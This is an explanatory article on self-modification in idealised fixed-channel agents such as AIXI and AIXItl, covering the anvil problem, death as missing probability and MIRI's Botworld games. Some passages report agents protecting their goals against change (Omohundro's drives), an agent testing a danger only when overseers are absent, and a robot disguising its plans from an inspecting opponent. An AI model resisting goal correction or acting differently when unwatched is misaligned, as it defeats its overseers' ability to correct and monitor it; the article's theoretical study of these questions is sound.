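# Self-modification in agents whose inputs and outputs are fixed channels

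## Agents, environments and the channels between them

A fixed-channel agent is a mathematical model of a decision-maker that stands outside the world it acts on. The agent sends signals called actions to the world and receives signals called percepts from it, and nothing else passes between them. Many formal theories of rational choice have this structure, as does AIXI, a theoretical ideal of general artificial intelligence that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000. Researchers also call such agents "Cartesian" or "dualistic", after Descartes' separation of mind from matter.

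Unlike a fixed-channel agent, a real decision-maker such as a computer program runs on hardware in the same world as everything it controls, and it can rewrite its own files if it has access to them. Such a rewrite is self-modification, a change to the rule that will choose the agent's later actions. Theorists want to know whether a capable program would rewrite itself, and whether its goals would survive. They have often studied these questions using fixed-channel agents, because those are the agents they know how to prove things about. It isn't obvious that the fixed-channel model can express these questions, so we should examine carefully what it contains.

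### One cycle of interaction

In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Hutter (2003) models the agent and the environment as two Turing machines (the standard idealisation of a computer) that share two tapes and interact in steps. In each step, the agent writes an action on the first tape, and the environment reads it and writes a percept on the second. The agent reads the percept, and the next step begins. Each machine also has a private work tape that the other can neither read nor write. This matters because it makes percepts the only thing that reaches the agent from outside.

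A percept usually consists of an observation, such as a camera image, and a numerical reward. An agent that plays chess might receive a reward of +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 at all other times. The history is the sequence of all actions and percepts so far. After two steps it is a₁e₁a₂e₂, where a stands for an action and e for a percept.

A policy is a function that gives the next action for every possible history, including histories that will never occur. An environment is a function that gives the probability of each possible percept, given a history and the action that follows it. Kim and Lee (2026), in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, also let the policy give probabilities, so an agent may act at random. Together, a policy and an environment fix the probability of every course the interaction could take. Since both functions take in the whole history, the environment can be arbitrarily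 complicated, and can include weather or an opponent who remembers a move from years ago.

### Utility, discounting and value

A utility function defines the agent's goal by assigning a number to each history, which makes it possible to compare policies. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) uses numbers between 0 and 1, and treats reward as the special case in which the utility of a history is the last reward received. The agent adds up these utilities over time, multiplying each one by a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, once for every step of delay. The value of a policy is the expected discounted sum, given the agent's beliefs about its environment.

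An agent faces a machine with two levers. The left lever gives a reward of 0.5 on every pull, and the agent knows this. The right lever gives either 1 on every pull or always 0, and the agent assigns probability 1/4 to the first possibility. The discount factor γ is 0.9, so pulling left forever is worth 0.5 + 0.45 + 0.405 + … = 5. The agent could instead try the right lever once, keep pulling it if it gives a reward, and otherwise return to the left lever for good. With probability 1/4, this plan gives 1 at every step, which is worth 10. With probability 3/4, it gives nothing on the first step and 0.5 on every later step, which is worth 0.9 × 5 = 4.5. The expected value is 0.25 × 10 + 0.75 × 4.5 = 5.875, which is more than 5, so the agent should try the right lever.

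An agent with γ = 0.5 should not. For that agent the left lever is worth 1 and the experiment 0.875. The two policies break even at γ = 2/3. (Kim and Lee multiply every value by 1 − γ to keep it between 0 and 1, which changes no choice.)

### AIXI and AIXItl

AIXI considers every environment that a computer program could generate, whereas the lever-puller considered only two. Each program gets a starting weight that halves with every extra bit of its length, so simpler environments count for more. The weighted average over all these programs is called the universal mixture. In the informal account in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Hutter, 2012), AIXI learns by eliminating programs whose output disagrees with the history. It then takes the action with the highest expected total reward under the remaining programs, assuming it will keep choosing actions in the same way.

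Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) explain in *From AGI to ASI* that AIXI is optimal in the sense that no other agent has a higher expected reward under the same weighting, although AIXI does not earn the most reward in every environment. In the lever example, if the right lever is dead, an agent that never touches it does better than one that tests it, even though testing it was the better bet beforehand. The weighting depends on the programming language used to measure program length, and Genewein and colleagues grant that this choice may matter in practice.

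No computer can run AIXI. Comparing a program with the history requires knowing the program's output, and some programs run forever without producing any more. *A Gentle Introduction to Quantum Computing Algorithms with Applications to Universal Prediction* (2020) gives the usual reason, which is that there is no way to determine whether a given program will halt. Some uncomputable things can still be approached by a program that keeps revising its answer until it settles on the right one, though nobody can tell when it has done so. *On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) proves that AIXI, with an infinite future and the usual definition of value, cannot be approached even in this way. One obstacle is that when two actions are exactly equal in value, either will do, but it is hard to find out that they are equal. A variant that accepts any action within a small margin of the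 best, and that computes value by a slightly different recursion, can be approached in this way.

AIXItl is Hutter's computable substitute for AIXI. It considers only programs of at most l bits that produce an output within t units of time per step. Each program must output an action and an estimate of the reward it can expect to get. Before the first step, AIXItl searches all proofs up to a certain length and keeps only the programs proven never to overestimate this reward. At every step, it runs all the remaining programs and takes the action with the highest estimate.

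Hutter proved that AIXItl does at least as well as any program of length at most l and computation time at most t per step whose reward claims have a short enough proof. Programs are compared by the reward they can justify, not the reward they would actually get, so a program that acts very well but cannot justify its choices is not selected. AIXItl also needs on the order of t × 2ˡ units of time per step. For l = 100, a very short program, that is about 10³⁰ times t.

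### Learning and self-modification

An agent that pulls the right lever, gets nothing and then pulls the left one has changed its behaviour but not its rule. One could write the rule down before the first pull: with an empty history, pull right; after a payment of 1, keep pulling right; after a payment of 0, pull left from then on.

Q-learning, a standard method in reinforcement learning, is a less obvious case. A Q-learning program keeps a table that estimates the long-run reward for each action in each state of its environment, and it mostly takes the action with the highest entry. After each step, it moves the entry for the action it just took slightly towards the reward received plus the discounted highest entry for the new state. After a million steps, the action with the highest entry may have changed in nearly every state. But the initial table, the update rule and the history determine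 the current table, which in turn determines the next action, or its probability if the program sometimes explores at random. Everitt and colleagues therefore do not count Q-learning as self-modification. The program follows a single policy over histories while its map from states to actions changes. The same is true of AIXItl, which may carry out one program's proposal at one step and another's at the next, but always uses the same procedure to choose among them.

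Self-modification replaces the policy itself. Everitt and colleagues give the example of the Gödel machine, Jürgen Schmidhuber's design for a program that may rewrite any part of its code after proving that the rewrite is beneficial.

The line is less clear than these examples suggest. Suppose a program rewrites itself in a way that depends only on its history, and the hardware carries out the rewrite faithfully. The original program and the history still determine every later action, so an observer who saw only the two channels could describe the agent's behavior before and after the rewrite as one policy. Describing it as self-modification means tracking which rule is in force at each step. One can then ask whether the agent would choose its successor (the agent that acts at the next step) and by what standard. A change from outside is harder to describe as one policy. If an engineer overwrites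 the program between two steps, the next action depends on what the engineer typed, and the history may contain no trace of it.

### Why an agent might protect its goals

An agent is reflectively stable if it would choose not to replace its own decision procedure or goals when given the option. The AI Alignment Forum entry *Reflective stability* applies the term to one trait at a time, so an agent can be stable in its goals but unstable in how it makes decisions. For example, a machine that values only paperclips is stable in that goal because it would build only successors that share it.

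The entry contrasts this with a satisficer, an agent that accepts any option whose expected utility reaches some threshold. Suppose the threshold is 10, building another satisficer has an expected utility of 12, and building a maximiser has an expected utility of 40. Both options pass. The satisficer accepts building another satisficer, which the entry calls reflective consistency, but it may just as well turn itself into a different kind of agent.

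*The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007) gave an influential argument for expecting nearly any capable system to have stable goals. Self-improvement is attractive because a better algorithm helps at every later step. Changing the goal is dangerous because it also affects every later step. A successor pursues whatever goal it has, so the future will probably contain more of what the agent now values if the successor shares the agent's present goal. The agent chooses by its present values, so it keeps that goal.

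*AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009) describes a book-loving agent that might acquire the goal of burning books, through a mutation or at the suggestion of a malicious arsonist. The changed agent would rate a burnt library highly, but this doesn't affect the decision to accept the new goal, because the agent makes that decision with its old utility function.

Omohundro allows three exceptions. An agent might have the peculiar goal that its own stored utility function be zero. Storing a large utility function might use so many resources that the agent would do better to delete an unused part. And an agent might deter an enemy by adding to its goals a desire for revenge, even to its own detriment, and letting the enemy see it. *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) describes a related case, in which a criminal system accepts law-abiding terms in its utility function to avoid incarceration.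 In all of these cases, something of value depends on what the agent physically contains. In Hutter's picture of the two machines, that information is on the private tape, which the environment cannot read.

The argument also assumes that the agent can foresee what a rewrite would do. *Preference stability*, an entry on the forum LessWrong, notes that a less advanced agent might not understand which modifications lead to which outcomes. Such an agent could have reason to preserve its goals but not know of any improvement that would preserve them. Everitt and colleagues later proved a version of Omohundro's claim for agents that evaluate their future in certain ways.

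### Alexei and Emmy

Omohundro's argument is about systems that can access their own code. In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) use two characters to show how much the fixed-channel model differs from such systems.

Alexei is playing a video game. He sees the game only through the screen and affects it only through the controller. He can hold every game it might be entirely in his head, so he is uncertain only about which one he is playing. Nothing in the game can alter his brain, so he never has to think about himself and can treat himself as a single unchanging atom. AIXI is the formal version of Alexei. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) write that AIXI's actions adapt to its percepts, but its policy is fixed and nothing in the environment overwrites it.

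Emmy is part of the world she acts in. She has no fixed output channel like a game controller, and no clean boundary separates her outputs from the rest of the world. She is smaller than the world, so she cannot hold a complete model of it. Her decision is itself a fact about the world, which makes it hard to say what would have happened if she had decided differently. She is made of the same kind of parts as everything around her, so she can modify those parts to improve herself, but she may damage her goals in the attempt. Demski and Garrabrant present these difficulties as entangled, since Emmy's ability to improve herself, for example, comes from being made of parts.

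*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) calls agents like Alexei "decoupled" and agents like Emmy "embedded". Alexei's choices are tractable because he is separate from the game. His options are a list of button presses, and he can work out what the game would do after each one without including himself in the calculation.

Everitt and colleagues mention a Mars rover that runs into a rock and damages its computer. The collision counts as a self-modification because it changes the rule that will choose the rover's later actions. In the model, the action was a command to the wheels, and the percept was whatever the sensors registered next. Both join the history, and the same policy then gives the next action, since a policy already specifies an action for every possible history. The environment's function produces only percepts, so the model cannot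 represent the damage to the computer as a change to the policy.

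## Why the standard model has no place for a change to the agent

AIXI's planning formula has no place for damage like the Mars rover's, and this affects which actions the agent prefers.

### The planning formula

Suppose AIXI is about to act at step t and will go on acting until step m. In the notation of Wyeth and Hutter, slightly simplified, it takes the action

argmax(aₜ) Σ(eₜ) max(aₜ₊₁) Σ(eₜ₊₁) … max(aₘ) Σ(eₘ) [rₜ + … + rₘ] × ξ(e₁…eₘ ‖ a₁…aₘ)

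where the round brackets after each operator hold the variable it ranges over. The sum rₜ + … + rₘ is the total reward along one possible future. The symbol ξ stands for the universal mixture, which gives the probability of the percepts e₁…eₘ if the agent takes the actions a₁…aₘ. It adds up 2^(−length) for every program that outputs exactly those percepts when it receives those actions. Each program must output the percept for a step before it reads any later action, so the environment cannot react to choices the agent has yet to make.

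Each Σ averages over the percepts that might arrive at one step, since the agent does not control them. Each max gives the value of the best action at one later step, given the percepts received by then. The argmax at the front returns the best action for the present step, rather than its value. With discounting, the formula extends to an infinite future.

One evaluates the formula backward from the last action. For example, a robot with two steps left can first either work, for a reward of 0.5, or overclock its processor, for a reward of 0.8. At the second step it can press a red button, for a reward of 1, or a blue button, for no reward. Overclocking will scramble the robot's program so that it presses blue. The formula gives working a value of 0.5 + max(1, 0) = 1.5 and overclocking a value of 0.8 + max(1, 0) = 1.8. The robot therefore overclocks, presses blue and receives a total reward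 of 0.8.

The robot was right about the buttons, but its formula mistakenly takes a max at the second step whatever the robot does at the first. Every later action in the formula comes from a max like this, so the formula cannot represent a different rule choosing that action.

This also removes any reason to improve the decision rule. The formula takes the maximum over actions at the second step, and no successor could choose an action with a higher value than that. Suppose the robot's processor is so slow that the robot would run out of time and press blue, while a faster processor would let it find that red is better. The formula uses the value of pressing red in both cases, so the faster processor adds no value. This is correct for AIXI, which by definition finds the best action, but wrong for a physical machine that only approximates AIXI and evaluates its plans with the same formula.

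A designer might try to add self-modification by connecting the output channel to the machine's own code. In the post *Failures of an Embodied AIXI*, Soares objects that the result would no longer be AIXItl. One commenter replied that it would still be AIXItl at the first step, but expected it to do badly because it would start without a good model of self-modification and would very probably replace itself with something useless.

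### The anvil problem

Suppose AIXI runs on an impossibly powerful computer and has a robot arm, an anvil and a clear view of the computer. It has never seen what happens when an anvil lands on the computer. *Embedded Agency* notes that a fixed-channel agent may act to gather information, but only to rule out possible games. Dropping the anvil on the computer could look like a useful experiment to an agent that expects its percepts to continue afterwards.

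Bensinger (2014), in *The Problem with AIXI*, argues that AIXI does expect this. The post is a dialogue in which "Rob B" presents arguments from Bensinger and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky to Xia, an invented defender of AIXI. What AIXI would expect to see after the blow depends on its past experience. If it has only ever seen a laboratory, it will probably expect to keep seeing the laboratory. If grit has sometimes clouded its camera lens, it might expect a better view with the camera out of the way.

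Bensinger also argues that such an agent sees no value in improving itself. In *The Problem with AIXI*, AIXItl at best wants the upgrades that its programmers have rewarded, because it treats an upgrade as a movement that makes people press the reward button. It cannot consider that the upgrade will change its later choices. Bensinger adds that if AIXI built computable machines to work in its environment, it would soon learn not to give them its own fixed-channel design.

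These charges contain three claims, and the weaker ones could be true even if the stronger ones are false. The strongest is that AIXI cannot represent a change to itself. A weaker claim is that it can represent the change but could not learn from percepts what the change would do. The weakest is that it might not learn this before making a mistake it cannot undo.

### What AIXI can represent

AIXI's formula cannot represent the replacement of AIXI's own rule, but an environment can imitate the effects of many such changes through the input and output channels. For example, a program could behave like ordinary physics until the anvil falls, then ignore every action and output only a black image with a reward of 0. This program is a computable environment, so AIXI gives it some weight.

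The robot with the two buttons also has a stand-in, an environment in which neither button gives a reward after overclocking. Under that hypothesis, overclocking is worth 0.8 + max(0, 0) = 0.8, so the robot works instead. The hypothesis is false about the red button, but it predicts the right percepts because the damaged robot presses the blue button and gets no reward.

Partial damage works the same way. If a fault moves the left arm whenever AIXI selects the right, an environment that swaps the two commands predicts every percept. Bensinger posted anonymous comments on his criticisms from three AIXI researchers, one of whom made this point about computable distortions in general. The same researcher saw no real distinction between receiving no more observations and receiving a fixed observation of "nothing", with a fixed reward, forever.

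Upgrades are harder to fit into the standard model. The swapped arms are a case of action corruption, where the body carries out a different action from the one the agent selected. An environment can account for that difference. But when a slow machine presses blue because it ran out of time, blue is the action it selected, so there is no difference to account for. According to the formula, the machine will still choose better next time.

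Bensinger answers that a stand-in leaves out something important. A human who watches other people die or suffer brain damage can draw conclusions about a class of minds that includes their own. AIXI cannot do this directly, because it is uncomputable and no program in its mixture computes it. AIXItl is computable but too large to be one of its own hypotheses. Xia replies that a small program can encode generalisations about larger ones, much as a brain can think about a galaxy. Xia seems to be right at least about the anvil, because AIXI needs a hypothesis about its percepts after the blow, and that hypothesis does not have to contain a copy of AIXI.

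### What AIXI could learn about its hardware

AIXI can have a hypothesis available without believing it, so Xia's plan is to give it better data. Engineers could scan the machine's transistors and feed the readings into AIXI's percepts. They could also hold a magnet to one of its fuses and let it watch its right arm slow down. With enough data like this, AIXI would have an accurate model of its hardware and could generalise to damage it had never experienced.

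Hutter apparently holds a similar view. According to a commenter on *The Problem with AIXI* who had discussed the question with him, he thinks roughly that AIXI will see itself act through its camera, as people see their own hands when they write. The commenter says AIXI will also model its hardware, except perhaps the part that produces and stores its actions.

Bensinger's objection rests on program length. A program that reproduces everything AIXI has perceived so far and then halts, or switches to a special "death" symbol forever, needs more bits than the shortest program that reproduces the same data and carries on in the same way. Nothing in AIXI's experience justifies the extra bits. Xia points out that after 12, 10, 8, 6, 4 a good predictor would rank 2, 0, 0, 0 and so on among its top guesses, so endless zeros can be a natural continuation. Bensinger answers that a real agent's history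 looks nothing like that sequence, because it rises and falls irregularly and every run of zeros in it has eventually ended.

The argument is weaker than it looks, because a fixed amount of evidence can offset the extra bits. A rule about hardware that takes 20 more bits to state than its rival starts with about a millionth of the rival's weight. If the rule correctly predicts the effects of partial damage, while the rival treats each effect as a coin toss, the two have equal weight after twenty observed effects.

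Evidence cannot distinguish between two programs that agree about all partial damage and differ only about total destruction, so their relative weight depends on their length. Bensinger assumes that the program on which experience continues is shorter. A commenter called Cyan asked why Bensinger was so convinced of this. The question is fair, because a law that holds for every blow except the fatal one also needs bits to state the exception. One of the anonymous researchers thought that suitable experience could bring the probability AIXI assigns to dying at a given time arbitrarily close to 1, and said that this deserved a formal proof or disproof.

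Other commenters tried to construct such experience. In a case from itaibn0, one AIXI agent runs on several machines that share data from different places. Whenever something destroys a machine, the agent can no longer see or act in that place. A reader, lmm, asked how the agent gets from "this city has gone dark" to "my goals are less likely to be fulfilled". The reply was that if losing machines never deprives the agent of anything it wants, even an agent that understands its place in the world has no reason to mind.

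A commenter called matheist imagined putting several copies of AIXItl in a room, where each could read the others' observations and rewards, and dropping an anvil on one. The survivors would then read garbage from a machine that had until then behaved just like them. Another reader had objected to a simpler version of this case, saying that when a twin is destroyed, the survivor's own percepts don't end and it only receives one more. That is true, but no living human has experienced death either, and people still learn to expect it from what happens to others.

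The dispute is therefore about whether AIXI's mixture would favour the right extrapolation, which nobody in the exchange proved or disproved. Bensinger granted that the criticism is "very wrong" if AIXI begins without a conception of death but eventually arrives at one.

### Mistakes that end the learning

An agent that would eventually learn the truth may not survive long enough to do so. Cyan observed that children would be maimed or killed by "exactly that kind of mistake" if their parents did not watch them. Other critics on the forum argued more generally that any agent that learns by trial and error can destroy itself in a world where some acts are irreversible, whether or not it can represent itself. A robot that knows it is made of metal still has to find out that a particular liquid dissolves that metal.

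Bensinger accepted much of this. An agent that can think of itself as a physical object would also need large, representative data sets, so the right architecture might be necessary but not sufficient. Its advantage would be that it could study mice, people or simulated brains and apply the results to itself, assuming it is the same sort of thing as they are.

Engineers might also protect AIXI by lowering its reward as it approaches a cliff, so that it learns to stay away without any concept of death. Bensinger finds several weaknesses in this plan. It teaches AIXI to predict what the programmers consider deadly, so AIXI may ignore an exotic danger because it expects them to overlook it. A brief punishment near the edge also does not rule out a large reward at the bottom, so even a good Bayesian agent might jump to find out. Finally, AIXI may notice that punishments come only when people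 are near the reward button, and test the edge when nobody is there.

Xia suggests making AIXI expect a very large punishment for a fall. To work reliably, the punishment might have to be about as large as all the reward AIXI could otherwise receive up to its horizon, and Bensinger worries that fear of it would then dominate everything AIXI does. These problems seem to come from punishment as a teaching method as much as from fixed channels. An embedded agent trained with the same button could also learn to watch for the hands. But it would have a separate reason to avoid the cliff if it could work out that a smashed machine receives no reward.

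### Death as missing probability

In the usual mathematics of AIXI, the probabilities of the possible next percepts can add up to less than 1, and the missing probability can stand for death. Mathematicians call such a distribution a semimeasure. The shortfall arises because no algorithm can weed out the programs that stop producing output.

In *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) interpret the shortfall as the agent's estimate of its chance of dying. If only two percepts are possible next, with probabilities 0.6 and 0.3, the agent's estimated chance of death is the remaining 0.1. A policy gives an action only for a history that ends in a percept, so if no percept arrives, the agent never acts again.

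Martin and colleagues prove that this kind of death has the same value as entering a state that repeats one percept forever with a reward of 0. The two sums of expected reward are equal because one omits the futures after death and the other multiplies them by zero. The agent therefore behaves as if death gives a reward of 0, although no designer chose that number.

Because death is implicitly worth 0, subtracting a constant from every reward can change what the agent chooses. Suppose the agent receives a reward of 0.3 at every step it is alive, and the discount factor is 0.9. Living for ever is worth 3 and dying is worth 0, so the agent avoids death. If we subtract 1 from every reward, living for ever is worth −7 and dying is still worth 0, so the agent prefers to die. The choice changes because the subtraction applies only while the agent is alive to receive the reward. In ordinary reinforcement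 learning, where the probabilities add up to 1, the subtraction would lower the value of every policy by the same amount and change no choice.

Martin and colleagues prove two results for an agent that knows its true environment. If rewards are never negative and some available action has a value above zero, the agent will not take an action that is certain to kill it immediately. If all rewards are negative and such a fatal action is available, it will take one. They tentatively suggest using negative rewards as a safety device, so that an agent would destroy itself once it became competent enough, instead of improving itself towards superintelligence. They add that a suicidal agent would itself be a safety risk.

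AIXI does not know its environment, and what it learns about death can be badly wrong. Suppose the true environment kills the agent with probability 0.1 at each step, and the agent also considers a safe environment that gives the same percepts in the same proportions but never kills it. Each time the agent survives, the true hypothesis loses a tenth of its weight relative to the safe one. After 20 steps it has 0.9²⁰, or about 12%, of its original relative weight. Only the agent's death could be evidence for the true hypothesis, and the agent cannot update once it is dead. Martin and colleagues prove that, for a computable environment, AIXI's estimate of the chance of death on the path it actually follows tends to zero, whatever the true chance is.

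This does not make AIXI believe it can survive anything. In another of their examples, AIXI can take an action that is always safe or jump off a cliff to certain death, and it never jumps. As long as it doesn't jump, the deadly environment and its safe twin predict the same percepts, so AIXI's experience never makes the deadly one less probable relative to the safe one.

In the anvil case, these results are a reason for caution about Xia's lessons. An agent that starts with some fear of the anvil can keep that fear indefinitely if it never drops the anvil. But even if each experiment on its hardware carries a real risk of destroying it, the agent counts every survival as evidence that such experiments are safe.

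Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, know of no strong argument that the missing probability tends to coincide with a real chance of dying. Probability goes missing because some programs in the mixture stop making predictions, which may be a defect in those programs rather than evidence that the world is about to end. On this view, the missing probability represents ignorance about what comes next rather than death.

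The interpretation can change what the agent does. In an environment that Wyeth and Hutter call "perilous", action 1 safely gives a reward of 1. Action 2 gives a reward of 2, but each time there is a 1/2 chance that the interaction ends before the reward arrives. Rewards count for half at the first step, a quarter at the second, and so on. Always taking action 1 is worth 1, while always taking action 2 is worth 2 × (1/4 + 1/16 + …) = 2/3, so the agent takes action 1. A common repair is to rescale the remaining probabilities until they add up to 1, which removes the danger from the agent's calculations and makes always taking action 2 worth 2.

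Wyeth and Hutter also study the Choquet integral, a cautious rule for acting under ignorance that in effect assigns the missing probability to the least favourable continuation. If rewards run from 0 to 1, that continuation gives a reward of 0 for ever, and the agent values its options just as it does when the missing probability means death. If rewards run from −1 to 0, it gives a reward of −1 for ever, so the agent no longer has a reason to seek the end of its percepts, and the suicidal behaviour disappears.

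Under either interpretation, the missing probability concerns whether percepts stop or become unpredictable. A blow that changes the machine's decision rule but leaves it running need not reduce the probabilities, since the machine still receives percepts.

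## Games in which others read the agent's program or measure its heat

A machine's program can affect what happens to the machine even if nothing ever damages it, because others may read the program and respond to it. For example, a bank might inspect a trading program and refuse to deal with it if the code would allow it to default. In 2014 Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI, designed a game to show that AIXItl cannot learn to pass such an inspection.

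### How Botworld runs a program

The game takes place in Botworld, which MIRI's *New Report* describes as a toy environment for studying self-modifying agents. According to *Exploring Botworld*, Soares and Benja Fallenstein designed it for edge cases that existing models of agents often handle clumsily, such as an agent whose source code others can read.

Botworld is a grid of cells that contain robots and items. Each robot carries a small computer whose memory is a row of numbered registers. The source code, *Illiterate Botworld* (Soares, 2014), gives three registers fixed roles. Register 0 holds the program the robot is running, register 1 receives its input and register 2 holds its output.

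In each step, the simulator reads the command in every robot's register 2 and empties that register. It carries out the commands, writes a description of what happened into register 1, and then runs each robot's program for as many instructions as its processor allows. A robot can move, lift an item, drop an item, inspect another robot, destroy one, build one or pass. Inspecting a robot reveals its entire memory. Building a robot includes choosing what its memory will contain.

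A Botworld robot can rewrite itself while its program runs, because the program's instructions can write to any register, including register 0. The commands it outputs can't change its own memory.

### The Precommitment game

Rob, the robot that the player programs, starts in the left cell with cargo worth $1. Omega starts in the right cell with cargo worth $100 and enough shields that Rob cannot destroy it in time. After five steps, the player scores the value of everything held by robots in the left cell, so Rob can earn $1 by staying there.

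Omega will drop its cargo in the third step if it is sure that Rob will drop the $1 cargo in the same step. Simulating Rob's huge computer would be too much work, so Omega looks only at the first eight registers and refuses to trade unless they show a commitment in one particular form. Omega therefore refuses some robots that would have kept the bargain, but it cares only about never being cheated.

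The required form uses a "wait loop", a program that repeats until register 2 is empty. The simulator empties that register once per step, so a wait loop keeps the robot idle until the next step. Register 3 must be empty, and register 4 must hold the command to drop the cargo. Register 5 must hold a wait loop that runs register 6 when it ends. Register 6 must hold code that copies the command from register 4 into register 2 and then runs register 7, which must hold another wait loop. A robot running this sequence will drop its cargo in the next step and can do nothing else first. When the last loop ends, the robot may run any code, and Omega accepts any contents in the remaining registers.

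A winning robot moves right in step 1, then idles in step 2 with its registers in order while Omega inspects it. In step 3 both robots drop their cargo. Rob lifts the $100 cargo in step 4 and carries it home in step 5. Soares wrote a small program that does this.

### Why AIXItl never wins

*Failures of an Embodied AIXI* describes a hypothetical game in which AIXItl runs on Rob's computer, with register 1 as its input channel and register 2 as its output channel. The game repeats indefinitely, and Rob's memory carries over between rounds so that AIXItl can learn. At the end of each round, AIXItl's reward is the value of the cargo in the left cell if Rob is there, and 0 otherwise.

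AIXItl can learn a great deal about Omega, inspect Omega's code, and issue the same commands as the winning robot. But while it does so, Rob's registers hold AIXItl's program, which does not have the required form, so Omega keeps its cargo. AIXItl chooses only what goes into register 2, and nothing it can put there will rearrange the other registers. More training does not help, because AIXItl never succeeds, even by accident, and so has no success to learn from. Soares adds that the full, uncomputable AIXI would fail in the same way in a version of Botworld that could run it.

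The winning move here is not among AIXItl's actions, so it can fail without believing anything false. It could correctly learn that no sequence of its commands earns more than $1, and then stay at home. This differs from the anvil case, where the dispute was about whether AIXI could predict the results of an action.

Hutter's theorem about AIXItl's performance assumes that percepts depend only on the history of actions and percepts. In Botworld, two robots with the same history can receive different percepts because their memories differ. The theorem therefore does not apply, and the small winning program is not a counterexample to it.

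Soares accepts that one can always design a game that punishes a particular agent, which might be raised as an objection that this game is unfair. But he notes that Omega does not single out AIXItl, because it trades with any robot whose first eight registers are in order. A commenter objected that people would fail too, because nobody can turn their own brain into a fixed list of commands by force of will. Soares replied that "humans can't do X" is not a compelling reason to stop caring about X.

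The result depends on how Omega checks its partners. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* describes Oesterheld's program, which cooperates outright with a small probability ε. Otherwise it simulates its opponent and cooperates only if the simulated opponent does. When two such programs meet, each simulation may start another inside it, until one program in the chain cooperates outright. The program simulating it then cooperates too, and so on back to the start. If ε is 0.05, the chain contains 20 programs on average. This method also works on opponents whose code is hard to interpret, such as large neural networks.

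If Omega had the computing power to simulate Rob, it would not need the eight registers. AIXItl could then make the trade just by dropping its cargo in step 3. It could learn to do this from experience, because Omega's cargo would appear on the ground whenever AIXItl dropped its own.

### Running AIXItl on a virtual machine

Soares agreed that AIXItl could win if it were outside Botworld and designed Rob's program. A commenter on *Failures of an Embodied AIXI* proposed doing much the same thing inside Botworld by running AIXItl on a virtual machine, a simulated computer within the real one.

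In each cycle, the robot gives AIXItl a description of its current memory as a percept, and AIXItl outputs a whole new program as its action. The robot saves a backup of its memory, including AIXItl, then installs and runs the new program. When that program finishes, the robot restores the backup and the next cycle begins. To make this safe, the commenter would have the new programs written in a language in which every program eventually halts and none can touch the backup. The robot would also add to the end of every program an instruction to reload the backup.

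This makes the winning move an action. AIXItl can output a program that puts the eight registers in order, makes the trade, carries the cargo home and then restores AIXItl from a backup kept in the registers that Omega ignores. A wait loop halts only when the simulator empties register 2, so the language would need a special instruction for waiting, which the robot would translate into the exact loop that Omega expects.

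The planning formula also remains accurate, because AIXItl chooses every later action as long as the backup returns after each program. AIXItl will often lose only one cycle to a bad program, so it can try many programs and learn from the results.

Connecting the output directly to the program registers gives no such protection. Soares objected that the theorems about how AIXItl's predictions improve with experience assume that the machine remains AIXItl. Once it can choose new source code, nobody can be sure that its successor will even have a model of the environment. Soares thought it might be possible to train such a variant to behave like AIXItl most of the time and also win the game, but he did not find it obvious how.

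The commenter admitted that the virtual machine leaves some problems unsolved. AIXItl still does not understand that it might die, and the environment could interfere with the backup. AIXItl also cannot control the backup, which matters if Omega objects to it. For example, if Omega rewards only robots whose entire memory consists of the shortest program that does nothing, a robot with a backup fails the test whatever AIXItl puts in the rest of its memory.

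The commenter suggested letting each new program include its own procedure for saving and restoring AIXItl, with automatic checks that the procedure works. If Omega wanted a certain register to be empty, AIXItl could store the backup on a separate hard drive. This works only if Omega does not look everywhere. AIXItl also can never permanently replace its decision rule, because the design is safe only if the old rule always comes back.

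### The HeatingUp game

In the HeatingUp game, from the same post, Omega does not read Rob's program at all. Rob can cooperate or exploit, and Omega can cooperate or defect, with these payoffs:

| | Omega cooperates | Omega defects |
|---|---|---|
| Rob cooperates | Rob 2, Omega 2 | Rob 1, Omega 1 |
| Rob exploits | Rob 3, Omega 0 | Rob 1, Omega 1 |

Rob can exploit Omega only after a long computation, which heats up Rob's processor. Omega can measure the heat, and defects if and only if Rob heats up. Rob's best plan is therefore to cooperate without thinking hard, for a payoff of 2. AIXItl cannot do this because it runs a vast number of programs before every action, so it heats up even when it is going to cooperate. Omega then defects, and AIXItl gets a payoff of 1.

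*Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models* (Soares, 2015) gives a second version, with a box of prizes instead of Omega. An agent may take one prize, for a reward of 1, or crack the box open and take all ten, for a reward of 10. Cracking the box requires reversing a hash, which takes an enormous amount of computation. If a thermometer in the box detects too much heat, the box destroys the prizes and the reward is 0.

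AIXItl does roughly the same amount of computation whichever action it takes, so an observer can't infer its plans from its heat. If its normal heat sets off the thermometer, it always gets 0. If its normal heat doesn't, and one of the programs it runs anyway can reverse the hash, it can take all ten prizes without getting hotter.

Wyeth (2025), in *Unbounded Embedded Agency*, does not think the HeatingUp game is a very good example. If an approximation of AIXI controls which computations run on its hardware, it will learn how they affect its surroundings, including the heat they give off. If it does not control them, the problem is somewhat unfair, though with enough experience the agent could still predict that it will heat up. Which case applies depends on where one draws the boundary around the agent. Wyeth prefers a version in which overheating makes the machine take actions it did not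 intend.

Soares and Wyeth largely discuss different agents. AIXItl has no action that reduces its own computation, so it gets 1 even if it predicts the heat perfectly. A machine that only approximates AIXI could have such an action, for example one that limits its next computation to one second. It would find that Omega cooperates after short computations, and could learn to get 2.

However, such a machine would still misjudge how much to think if it used AIXI's planning formula, which ignores the effect of computing time on later choices. The machine would take into account that thinking less reduces heat, but not that it leads to worse choices. This does no harm in the HeatingUp game, where the right choice is easy. In a game of chess with a small penalty for heat, the machine would think too little and lose.

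A reader of Soares's post proposed that Rob do expensive computations in every round but still cooperate most of the time, so that Omega learns nothing from the heat. Suppose Rob cooperates in 60% of rounds. Omega then averages 1.2 by cooperating and 1 by defecting, so cooperating is better for Omega. Rob averages 2.4, more than staying cool would earn. AIXItl would be well suited to this strategy, since it is always hot.

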